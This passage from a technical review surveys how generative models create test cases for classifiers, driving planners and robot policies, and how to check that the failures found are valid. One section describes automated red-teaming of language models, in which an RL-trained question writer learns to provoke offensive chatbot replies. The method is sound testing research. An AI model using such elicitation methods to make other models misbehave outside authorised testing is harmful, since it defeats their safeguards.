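This may be less true of agents. A classifier can fail on an average-looking picture, but a planner that crashed in average traffic would be unusable, so the failures left in a usable planner are more likely to occur only in unusual traffic. The experiment used only small images and StyleGAN generators, and Merabishvili and colleagues caution that the effects may differ in more complex domains and with other kinds of generator.

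### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models that accept text prompts have a setting called the guidance scale. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the predictions:

prediction = without prompt + s·(with prompt − without prompt)

A higher s makes the image follow the prompt more closely, usually with less variety. It can also lower image quality, so the highest value does not always give the most realistic images. Maryam and colleagues used s = 3.5 to create starting images and s = 1.4 to mutate them. They write that these values favour variety among the starting images and preserve the label during mutation. By their own description of s, the values should have the opposite effect, and they did not report comparing other values.

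Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, control a diffusion model in another way. They leave the original network unchanged and add a second network that modifies its internal values:

new values = original network's output + γ·(second network's output)

With γ = 0, the model generates ordinary images. The second network's connections start at zero, so the first image is ordinary. The method then adjusts that network for each test case until the image causes the desired mistake. In the paper's tests, human raters judged the images up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier methods.

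This γ works in the opposite direction to the prompt's guidance scale, so raising it moves the result further from what the model would normally generate. Papers on driving tests also use "guidance" in this sense, so "high guidance" may mean a strict search in one paper and a loose one in another.

### STRIVE's prior and its filter

STRIVE shows how a tester can be strict about most of a scenario and lenient about the part that causes the failure. The search minimises the sum of four terms:

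L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

The term L_adv rewards collisions. If dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the planner's car at time t, then

L_adv = Σᵢₜ δᵢₜ·dᵢₜ², where δᵢₜ = exp(−dᵢₜ) / Σⱼₛ exp(−dⱼₛ)

The weights δ sum to 1 and change with the distances, so the search can switch attacking vehicles and nobody has to choose one beforehand.

L_prior penalises improbable driving:

L_prior = −(1/N)·Σᵢ γᵢ·log p(zᵢ | past movements, map), where γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

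N is the number of other vehicles. If a van accounts for 0.9 of the total weight in δ, its γ is 0.1, so the penalty for improbable driving by the van is a tenth of what it would be for a vehicle far away. Rempe and colleagues used this weighting to relax the penalty that had made collisions hard to produce.

The prior for each vehicle is a normal distribution, so L_prior by itself would pull every vehicle towards the most probable way of driving, much as a density penalty pulls vectors towards zero. L_init partly corrects this by using the same γ to penalise the squared distance between each latent vector and its starting value. The starting values represent recorded driving, so this keeps the search near something that actually happened. L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting one another or leaving the drivable area.

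Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 recorded eight-second sequences and used a rough filter to pick fewer than 500 that seemed likely to give a useful collision. They let the search change the last six seconds of each. A rule-based planner they built for the study crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before they were altered.

The filter for avoidable collisions changes the latent vector that represents the planner's car, favouring paths that are probable under the prior. It found a safe path for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes.

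Such a path shows that the crash was physically avoidable, but the search uses the other vehicles' future movements, which a driver doesn't know in advance. A failed search is also weak evidence that a crash was unavoidable, because the optimiser may have missed a solution, or the only solution may have been an emergency swerve, which the prior penalises. The filter may therefore discard some real failures along with the false ones.

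The scenarios exposed a real fault in the planner, which could not change lanes. Most of the head-on and rear collisions still happened under every combination of settings the researchers tried. They knew about this fault beforehand, so the result shows that STRIVE can expose a known fault, which is easier to confirm than a new one.

When Rempe and colleagues tuned the planner's settings on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenes, its crash rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in held-out generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. They avoided this increase by giving the planner separate settings for dangerous situations and a learned component that determines when to use them. A team without such a component would need to know how often the generated scenes occur in real driving before deciding how much weight to give them.

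### Diffusion models for driving

A penalty weight is unnecessary if the search can sample failures in proportion to their probability. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* attempts this for a car crossing a junction while another vehicle approaches. The car's sensor misjudges the other vehicle's position and velocity at each of 23 moments, and the model generates the whole series of errors, ε. The target is

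p(ε | collision, s₀) ∝ p(collision | ε, s₀)·p(ε)

where s₀ is the starting positions and velocities. Under this formula, a series of errors appears often if it is likely to cause a collision and also likely to occur.

Here p(ε) is an assumed normal distribution of sensor errors, and the researchers set its scale to get a reasonable failure rate. So "realistic" means likely under this assumed distribution. The study provides no evidence about how real sensors behave, and no part of the model learns from recorded traffic.

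Training begins with a batch of errors drawn from p(ε). In each round, the researchers simulate the batch, keep the 10% of errors that brought the vehicles closest together, train the model on those, and use it to generate the next batch. The published algorithm does not reweight later batches by p(ε), so it does not guarantee that the failures will keep the right proportions.

The researchers therefore compared the results with brute-force simulation, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. For one direction of approach, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the trained model's samples caused a collision. For all four directions, the model's failures lay mostly where the true failures did, though for one direction they covered only 43% of the true variety. A method can produce failures more often by repeating a few easy ones. When the other vehicle came from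 the north, the cross-entropy method produced collisions 1.3% of the time, against 0.5% for the trained model, but covered about half as much of the variety.

Other diffusion methods use learned traffic and push it towards danger while the model removes the noise. In simplified form, each step becomes

new step = model's step + s·(direction that improves the score J)

*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) applies this push to the predicted noise, and *LD-Scene* (2025) applies it to the predicted average of the next, less noisy version. In both papers, J combines a reward for danger with rules for realistic driving. It penalises vehicles for leaving the road, and it penalises any two vehicles other than the car under test when the distance between them is less than the sum of their radii plus a safety buffer.

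These rules are easy to inspect, but they can exclude realistic accidents. In real accidents, a car may leave the road and come back, or hit a second car that then hits a third. A strong enough penalty on such events would keep them out of the tests, even if the learned traffic model could generate them.

### The KL penalty in tests of language models

Testers of language models face the same choice when they train one model to write questions that make another misbehave. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a DeepMind chatbot for offensive replies. They trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of questions that earn a reward. The reward was higher when a classifier judged the chatbot's reply offensive. The training loss was

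loss = α·KL + (1 − α)·(reinforcement learning loss)

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the question writer's probabilities for the next word or word piece and those of the model it started from. A higher α keeps the questions closer to what that model would write.

Before this training, an ordinary language model with a simple prompt wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them got an offensive reply. With α = 0.3, over 40% of the trained model's questions got one, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With α only slightly higher, at 0.4, the questions were about as effective and varied as those written by people paid to provoke a chatbot, so the test found many kinds of failure instead of mostly one.

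A stricter KL penalty increased variety here, whereas truncation mostly reduced it. Truncation narrows the range of images the generator can produce. The KL penalty keeps the question writer close to a starting model that already writes many kinds of question, which stops it from repeating the best one. The penalty also applies to the whole distribution of questions, so it doesn't pull the search towards the single most probable question the way a density penalty pulls it towards zero.

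A KL penalty with weight β on complete questions has a known best solution:

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β)

Here p₀ is the starting model's distribution and R(x) is the reward for question x. A question that is practically impossible under p₀ stays that way unless its reward is enormous, so the starting model determines which failures remain hidden. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that a biased question-writing model will produce too few questions about some topics and groups of people. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions to make each topic and group more likely to appear.

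*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that raising the weight of the KL penalty made the questions more varied but much less effective, since the model then imitates a starting model that may be poor at provoking failures. The paper instead adds a reward for new questions, which shrinks when the model repeats itself. This lets the tester increase variety without keeping the model closer to the starting model.

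### Searching rare regions on purpose

CIT4DNN, the method of Dola and colleagues, lets the tester choose and vary how far test vectors lie from ordinary latent vectors. The tester specifies a band of probability, and the method uses the chi distribution to convert it into a range of vector lengths. The method divides each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability and generates tests that cover every combination of intervals for any three dimensions, as long as the combination fits within the chosen lengths.

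The rare band contains both unusually short and unusually long vectors, because random sampling seldom produces either. For a VAE with nine latent dimensions, the central 99% of vectors have lengths between about 1.3 and 4.9. The zero vector falls outside this range, even though it has the highest probability density.

Dola and colleagues compared the central 99% with a band between 99.99% and 99.9999%, which random sampling hits about once in 10,000 attempts. They counted a failure whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed. For the two tasks with numerical outputs, they counted outputs as disagreeing only if they had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

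| Images | Failures in the central 99% | Failures in the rare band |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Aircraft runways | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

For four of the five datasets, a search confined to ordinary vectors would miss the region where failures are most frequent. The failure rate outside the ordinary vectors is much higher only for digits, and it is no higher for the driving images.

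Some of the extra failures may be false, because two networks can disagree about an image that nobody could identify. The researchers compared the realism of their tests with that of ordinary VAE samples only within the central 99%, and they expect vectors too far out to stop resembling the training data. The distance at which that happens is unknown and probably differs for each generator.

The method could be useful for agents because it needs only a generator with a standard normal latent space. However, the study tested single images, and the method does not ensure that a scenario is solvable. A tester could run the search in several bands, from ordinary to rare, and report the failures for each band separately. An engineer could then fix the failures in ordinary scenarios immediately and check those from the rare bands by hand.

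## Checking whether the failures found are valid

A search reports every scenario in which the system failed, including those that no system could have handled. Even if a generator rarely produces invalid outputs, they can account for most of the reported failures. Suppose 1% of its outputs are invalid, and the system fails on 50% of the invalid ones but only 0.1% of the valid ones. Out of a million outputs, 10,000 are invalid and cause 5,000 failures, while the other 990,000 cause 990. About 83% of the reported failures are invalid.

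In general, if a share i of the outputs is invalid and the system fails at a rate f₁ on invalid outputs and f₀ on valid ones, then

invalid share of failures = i·f₁ / (i·f₁ + (1 − i)·f₀)

The share of reported failures that are invalid grows as the system under test gets better. If engineers reduce the failure rate on valid outputs to 0.01%, about 98% of the reported failures are invalid. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of their own that is consistent with this. Failures in that experiment were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

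These figures assume that the tester draws outputs at random. A search returns a larger share of invalid outputs, because invalid outputs tend to get good scores. The tester therefore has to check whether the failures found are valid. A sample of the generator's ordinary outputs could be 99% valid and still provide almost no evidence that the failures are.

### What people see in the failures

Riccio and Tonella compare five test generators for image classifiers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD adds random noise to one latent number at a time, and Feature Perturbations changes the values inside the first layers of a generative model. DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws the digit.

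Each tool produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 misclassified house numbers (SVHN), always starting from a 5. All the tools except DeepJanus also produced 20 pictures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, always starting from a pizza. Each picture received labels from two of 220 people recruited online. For digits, they could choose any digit or say that the picture showed none. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the classifier's answer, another real-world object or no real-world object.

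Each cell below gives the share of pictures that people judged valid, followed by the share of valid pictures that kept their original label. Riccio and Tonella left out the pictures on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
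| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

The assessors agreed that 67 of SINVAD's 100 reported failures were valid images of house numbers, but only about 6 of those still showed the original 5. In the rest, the search had turned the 5 into a different digit. The number of reported failures is about 16 times the number of confirmed errors.

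The 60% for SINVAD on ImageNet is much less certain, since the assessors agreed about only 10 of its 20 pictures. Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. This would explain the ImageNet results, but Feature Perturbations also lost about half the labels on both sets of digits, so the restriction is not enough to preserve labels.

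Some of the label loss on house numbers may occur because the original photographs are hard to read. They are 32 pixels wide and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. DLFuzz makes almost invisible changes, yet only half of its valid house numbers kept their label. Asking people to label the unaltered photographs would show how much of the loss comes from the photographs themselves.

### The same search through three generators

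The five tools differ in how they search as well as in what they search, so the study can't show which kind of generator is best. Maryam and colleagues ran one search loop through a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, starting from up to 100 images for each. They recruited 364 assessors, again with two per picture. With the larger step size, the numbers of reported failures, valid failures, and valid failures that kept their label were:

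| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

On CIFAR-10, only 5 of the GAN's 69 failures were valid and kept their label, compared with 37 of 87 for the diffusion model. A reviewer would have to look at about 14 GAN failures to find one true error, but only two or three from the diffusion model. On handwritten digits and house numbers, however, the diffusion model gave the fewest true errors.

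Besides its design, the diffusion model had the advantage of more training data. It was a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a very large collection of pictures, and the researchers only fine-tuned it for each task. The VAE and the GAN for CIFAR-10 learned from that dataset alone. The extra data could explain much of the difference between the models on photographs. Maryam and colleagues think the pretraining may also have worsened the diffusion model's results on handwritten digits, because a model trained on colour pictures had to adapt to greyscale ones.

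The diffusion model was also about a thousand times slower, taking 1.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture while the GAN took less than 2 milliseconds. This matters less for agents, because a single simulated run can take longer than generating the scenario.

The percentages in the two studies are not comparable, because Maryam and colleagues divide by all the failures, whereas Riccio and Tonella divide only by those on which the assessors agreed. Dividing by all the failures would lower Riccio and Tonella's figure for SINVAD's house numbers from 90% to 67%.

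### Automated validators

Labelling every failure by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that filter out invalid inputs. These filters need to be very accurate. If a filter removes 90% of the invalid failures in the opening example and wrongly removes 5% of the valid ones, it leaves 500 invalid failures and about 940 valid ones, so 35% of the remaining failures are still invalid.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced a validator that later work calls DAIV. It works as follows:

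1. Train a VAE on the classifier's training images. The decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel instead of a single picture.
2. Encode an image, decode it, and calculate how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. This is the reconstruction probability, and it tends to be low for images unlike the training data.
3. Choose a second dataset to stand for invalid images. It should have the same image size but different categories, such as clothing for a digit classifier.
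4. Calculate the reconstruction probability for both datasets, and choose the threshold that best separates them.
5. Reject any generated image that falls below the threshold.

In step 4, the best threshold is the one with the highest F-measure, where

F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If "positive" means invalid, precision is the share of rejected images that are invalid, and recall is the share of invalid images that the validator rejects.

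SelfOracle, which its developers first built for self-driving cars, doesn't need an invalid dataset. Its VAE outputs an ordinary picture, and the validator measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between that picture and the original. It then fits a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, ε, and the threshold θ is the value for which

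P(error > θ) = ε

Riccio and Tonella set ε to 0.01%, so that SelfOracle would reject about one ordinary image in 10,000.

Dola and colleagues applied their validator, DAIV, to tests from three existing generators and found that 42% were invalid on average. Human labels collected by Riccio and Tonella cast doubt on that figure. The human assessors agreed on the validity of 99 handwritten digits generated by DLFuzz, one of the three tools, and judged them all valid. DAIV rejected 59 of them. DLFuzz leaves faint noise in the background, while the training digits all have perfectly black backgrounds. SelfOracle, another validator, accepted all 99.

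Averaged over both validators and all the tools, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time. But SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the two tools that use generative models, produced 26 pictures that both assessors judged invalid, and neither validator rejected any of them.

Some of these were ImageNet pictures that Riccio and Tonella describe as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. The validators' VAEs had learned many small features from ImageNet, such as edges and textures, and could reconstruct almost any picture made of them. Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture in the study, so their average accuracy of 87% on that dataset is the same as a program that accepts everything would get.

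The validators also rejected valid images. DeepJanus redraws house numbers in black and white, which makes them look very different from the colour photographs in the training data. People recognised 46 of these images as house numbers, but both validators rejected all 46. SelfOracle accepted only one DeepJanus image, which people had judged invalid.

A tester who wants realistic photographs might be glad to exclude DeepJanus's drawings, which are valid but unrealistic. But reconstruction error cannot distinguish an unrealistic picture from a real one of a kind missing from the training data.

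A validator trained on the same data as the generator has the same gaps. Suppose both have learned only from recordings of dry roads. The generator will not produce a snowy road, and if a tester adds one by another method, the validator is likely to reject it. The validator then removes the hidden failures that the other method was meant to find. Training the validator on data from another source would help, as would having a person review a sample of the rejected scenarios.

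A learned prior can also make a valid test invalid. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm fail. The shape-editing method they adapted includes a diffusion model meant to make the edited shapes more plausible. On a USB plug, the diffusion model badly distorted the connector, even though the method was set to keep that part fixed. The researchers suspect that the model had seen few such plugs in training, and they left it out of their method.

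### High likelihood is not enough

Using a generative model's likelihood to check whether an image is realistic can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood of house numbers from SVHN. Flow models, VAEs and models that predict one pixel at a time all gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than images of the kind they had been trained on.

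A simple model shows how this is possible. It treats an image as 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density of an image x is then −½‖x‖² plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, this averages −1,536 for images from the model's own distribution and −384 for foreign images whose numbers have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5. The foreign images have a much higher density because they lie closer to the centre, just as latent vectors near zero do.

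Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values vary less than those in CIFAR-10. The effect did not occur in reverse, since models trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood. Riccio and Tonella used CIFAR-10 as the invalid dataset for house numbers, which is the easier direction. A validator that rejects only low scores may do worse on images that are smoother or simpler than the training data. A tester can reduce this risk by also rejecting unusually high scores.

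### Active learning and vision-language judges

Newer validators use human judgement, either directly or through models trained on far more data than the generator. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, built one for a company that looks for faults in photographs of power grids. The company adds artificial snow, rain and fog to its photographs for testing, and some of the altered photographs are useless.

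The validator HiL-TV compares each altered photograph with the original using 13 measures, including pixel differences, texture and VAE reconstruction error. A person labels some of the pairs as valid or invalid to train a small classifier. The classifier then labels the rest, but HiL-TV accepts only labels with a confidence above a chosen threshold. When no more labels pass the threshold, a person labels a few of the remaining pairs, the classifier trains again and the process repeats.

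HiL-TV was right 97.0% of the time on average across two datasets, and having a human in the loop improved accuracy by 7.5%. However, the classifier also trains on labels it assigned itself, so if it is confident and wrong, the mistake becomes training data without a person ever seeing it.

HiL-TV also needs an original image for comparison. A latent search could use the image it started from, but the comparison will be less meaningful as the search moves further from that image.

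Ghobari and colleagues include among their examples of invalid images a white-out in which even an expert could not see a fault in the power line. Excluding it makes sense for a classifier, because there is no right answer to give. But an agent may still have a right action, such as stopping a drone or handing control to a person, and a team that removes every unreadable image would never learn whether its agent takes that action.

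Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can judge images without an original to compare them with. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), one such model agreed with the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions about generated images. On 117 questions where the answer depended on specific evidence in the picture, agreement rose from 68.4% when the researchers asked the model directly to 91.5% when their procedure tied the answer to that evidence.

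A judge's overall score can hide particular weaknesses. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that multimodal models matched people's overall ratings but were far worse at noticing incorrect anatomy. Newer models are better at finding flaws, and in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) some scored higher overall than the best human participant. A tester who cares about a particular kind of flaw, such as a hand passing through a cup, should still measure the judge on that flaw.

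Judging a picture is also different from judging whether a traffic scenario could happen. To test the second, Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, made variants of driving scenarios and asked language models whether each was realistic. Some models were more consistent than others. The researchers suggest that a search could include such a model's answer in its score.

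Rewarding a judge's approval during the search would make the search more efficient, but the tester would then need a different judge for the final check, because the search will also find scenarios that the first judge approves by mistake. Generators that learn from a judge have the same problem. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), for instance, trains a driving generator with rewards that include a vision-language model's rating of physical plausibility, so a high rating from a similar model is weak evidence that the generator's scenarios are plausible.

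### Further checks for agents

A scenario that looks realistic is still useless for testing an agent if the task is impossible or if something other than the agent caused the failure.

The most direct way to show that a task is possible is to have another agent succeed at it without any information that the tested agent lacks. The path that STRIVE finds to avoid a crash does not meet this condition, since it depends on knowing how the other cars will move. Goel and colleagues came closer by retraining the robot's controller on two of the plug shapes that had made it fail. In simulation, its success rate rose from 25% to 87.8% on one shape and from 45% to 93.8% on the other. The arm could clearly do the task, but the new controller had trained on those exact shapes, so the result doesn't show that a controller without that training should have succeeded.

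To check whether the agent caused a failure, a tester can rerun the test with the same agent in a different simulator, or with a different program playing the human. This shows whether the failure depends on the simulator or on that program. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), the same robot controller was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another. A tester who had used only the second simulator might have blamed the controller for every failure. Rerunning failures is even more important when the simulator is a learned model, because it can predict events that would not happen.

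Searches are also good at finding bugs in the test setup. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) found failures in which the simulated arm could not reach some objects that the real arm could. Small errors in the file that describes the robot caused these failures, and the researchers corrected them. Counting these cases as valid failures would have wrongly attributed the errors in the file to the robot's planning.

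Bhatt and colleagues then tested whether four of the remaining failures would happen with a real robot arm. A person and the arm worked on the same three objects, and the arm was supposed to choose a different object from the person. The person copied the simulated human's movements while a camera tracked their hand.

In one of the four, the robot had finished with the third object and the person with the first. The robot estimated that the person was more likely to go to the first or third object next than to the second, so it headed for the second, but the person was going there too. By the time its estimate changed, the robot had to go all the way back to the first object, which caused a long delay.

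This shows that the failure can happen if a person moves that way, but not how often people do, because the user was following a script. Bhatt and colleagues say that a study with people acting freely would need very many participants to observe such rare failures. They also chose the four examples, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many of the other failures would carry over.

Goel and colleagues went further and measured success rates. They 3D-printed the two plugs and had a real robot arm try to insert each one 40 times.

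| Plug | Simulation | Real arm | Real arm after retraining on that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% | 85% and 95% |
| First altered shape | 25% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Second altered shape | 45% | 55% | 82.5% |

The original plug has two figures in the last column because the researchers retrained a separate controller for each altered shape. The real results are close to the simulated ones, which is good evidence that the failures do not come from the simulator. The researchers also printed an altered mustard bottle and an altered screwdriver. The rate of successful grasps fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver. Printing an object proves that its shape is physically possible, but not that a robot will ever encounter one like it. To check that, someone would have to compare the altered plugs with worn, damaged or badly made ones.

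An agreement rate between simulation and reality can be misleading if it covers successes as well as failures. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) reports a rate of 89% for a model that describes the inside of a car from a camera image, including whether the driver has fastened the seat belt and whether there is a baby on board. Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real car, using a doll for the baby. Rebuilding took up to six hours, and three people confirmed that every rebuilt scene matched its rendering.

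The 89% is the share of individual features on which the model was right in both versions or wrong in both. The 53 scenes included passed tests as well as failed ones. If a model got 10% of the features wrong in the renderings and none wrong in the real car, the agreement rate would be 90%, even though none of the failures had carried over. A tester should instead report the share of simulated failures that happened again in reality.

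Sorokin and Friedl also tried making the renderings look more like photographs. Image generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera angle, which changed the correct description of the scene. Transferring only the visual style of a real photograph was safer and raised the agreement rate by 2.6%.

Nobody can rebuild a motorway crash in this way. But *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-track testing, which uses a real vehicle away from public roads. A team could use a track to repeat the moments before a simulated collision, with soft dummies in place of the other cars.

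### A protocol for a human study

People's judgements are still the best evidence that a failure is valid and realistic, if the study is well designed. The procedure below combines practices from several studies with precautions based on their results.

1. Draw the sample at random from all the reported failures. If the search produced many near-copies, group similar failures first and sample from each group. Otherwise one type of failure may dominate the results. If an automated validator has removed some failures, sample those as well.

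2. Mix in real examples that the generator did not learn from, along with some generated scenarios that the agent handled correctly. If people reject 20% of the real examples, a similar rejection rate for the failures is no sign of a problem.

3. Hide where each example came from, as Merabishvili and colleagues did in their truncation study. For agents, the raters should first see the scenario without the agent's run, because a crash at the end may affect how plausible the beginning seems.

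4. Ask about each property separately. One question can establish what the right answer or action is, with options for "not part of this task" and "can't tell". Another can ask whether the scenario could occur in deployment, and a third whether a competent person could have avoided the failure. *WorldLens* (2025) asks raters whether a generated video "looks like a real-world driving recording" and lists what to look for, such as stable shapes and realistic shadows. That wording covers appearance, so a study of failures also needs a question about how the vehicles behave.

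5. Use at least three independent raters for each example, and include a few examples with obvious answers to catch people who are not paying attention. Members of the public can recognise a digit, but judging traffic or robot motion takes experience. The human study in *WAM-Sim0.1* used 15 experts in autonomous driving for its 60 scenarios.

6. Report disagreements instead of dropping them. For SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, the assessors agreed that 6 were valid and 4 were not, and they disagreed about 10. Depending on how one counts those 10, the valid share could be anything from 30% to 80%.

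7. Measure how consistent the raters are. *Text2Scenario* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenarios and not between raters or from chance. It was 0.76 for how rational the driving looked. A low value suggests that the question is unclear or that the raters lack the necessary knowledge.

8. Give the number of failures that pass every check, with a confidence interval. If 20 of 25 sampled failures pass, the 95% interval for the true share is about 61 to 91%. If 80 of 100 pass, it narrows to about 71 to 87%. For a search that reported 2,000 failures, the larger sample implies that between 1,400 and 1,700 of them are real.

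## Testing agents inside learned world models

In most of the tests described so far, a generator sets up the scenario and a separate simulator works out what happens when the agent acts. A world model is a learned model that replaces the simulator, predicting what happens next from the current state and the agent's action. Most recent world models for robots and cars make these predictions as video.

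In a test inside a world model, the agent receives camera images and chooses an action, the world model generates the next few images, and the agent uses those to choose its next action. This repeats until time runs out. A person or a vision-language model then watches the resulting video, called a rollout, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Researchers don't have to model every object by hand or write equations for cloth and liquids, which conventional simulators handle badly.

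### Errors in the consequences

In a learned world model, a valid and realistic scenario can still give the wrong result. Suppose a robot's gripper closes just beside a cup, and the next generated image shows the cup in the gripper. The real robot would have failed, but the rollout counts as a success. This can happen even when the scenario lies well inside the generator's range. Checking the starting scene can't catch the mistake, and a person who rates how real each image looks may miss it too.

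Small mistakes also accumulate, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied robot episodes of 20 to 30 generated segments each. If each segment independently had a 98% chance of getting everything important right, all 25 segments in a chain would be right only about 60% of the time.

They measured this decay over 40 seconds by comparing generated video with real recordings. For Stable Video Diffusion, a widely used video model, a standard measure of pixel similarity fell from 14.1 decibels in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. Another model did much better when the researchers gave it a memory of earlier images, and its score fell only from 19.8 to 17.4.

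Some common measures of video quality are poor guides to how well a world model reproduces a real robot's run. Ma and colleagues had people score rollouts from a public competition on whether they ended like the real run and how well they matched it visually. Models with a more stable background tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.45). A model that generates a still picture has a perfectly stable background but shows none of the robot's movement. A vision-language model's ratings of contact, friction and force had almost no relation to the human scores (−0.11).

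### The case for broad pretraining

A world model trained only on one company's recordings has the same gaps as those recordings. Many developers therefore start from a model trained on a large, varied collection of video, then adapt it to their own robot or car. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo presented a driving world model based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments. Waymo says the driving model can simulate situations its fleet has never observed.

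*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) gives the main argument for this approach. Different robots doing different tasks all obey the same physical laws, so a single model can learn from all of them. If that works, a tester can reach scenarios that a generator trained on local data would leave out.

But generating an unfamiliar scene is easier than predicting what happens in it. In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Vista, a driving world model, generate a collision. The version that had not trained on collisions couldn't do it. In one example, the other car disappeared from the road. After further training that included dashcam recordings of crashes, the model generated the collision. Vista builds on a general video model, so broad pretraining had not been enough for it to generate the collision.

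Ma and colleagues tested the value of broad data more directly. They adapted a video model using either robot recordings alone or those recordings plus internet and physics videos. The average of seven quality measures rose from 0.565 to 0.614 with the extra videos, and they concluded that broad data helps.

The largest gain by far, however, was in the stability of textures from one image to the next, which correlated negatively with human scores in the same study (−0.42). The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, and the accuracy of the robot arm's path also fell a little. Broad pretraining may still be valuable for unfamiliar scenes, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

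### The Veo study: predictions compared with real robots

The best evidence for world models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's Veo 2 video model to generate video from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. Their robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four camera views together to keep them consistent.

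They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The trials covered five tasks and eight checkpoints (saved versions) of a policy, the trained controller that turns images and instructions into movements.

The first test used familiar objects and surroundings, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones and ranked the policies almost correctly, but they were too low.

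To measure errors in the order, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n)·Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|·vᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the model misorders it with, then averages these values over all policies. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good therefore adds little to the result.

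The second test used conditions that the policies had not trained on. An image editor made one of four changes to the picture from the overhead camera: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo then filled in the other three views. The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and tested five of the policies in them.

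For the best policy, the model predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the background more, and the new objects the most. These predictions agreed with the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. This is encouraging, but there were only four conditions. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

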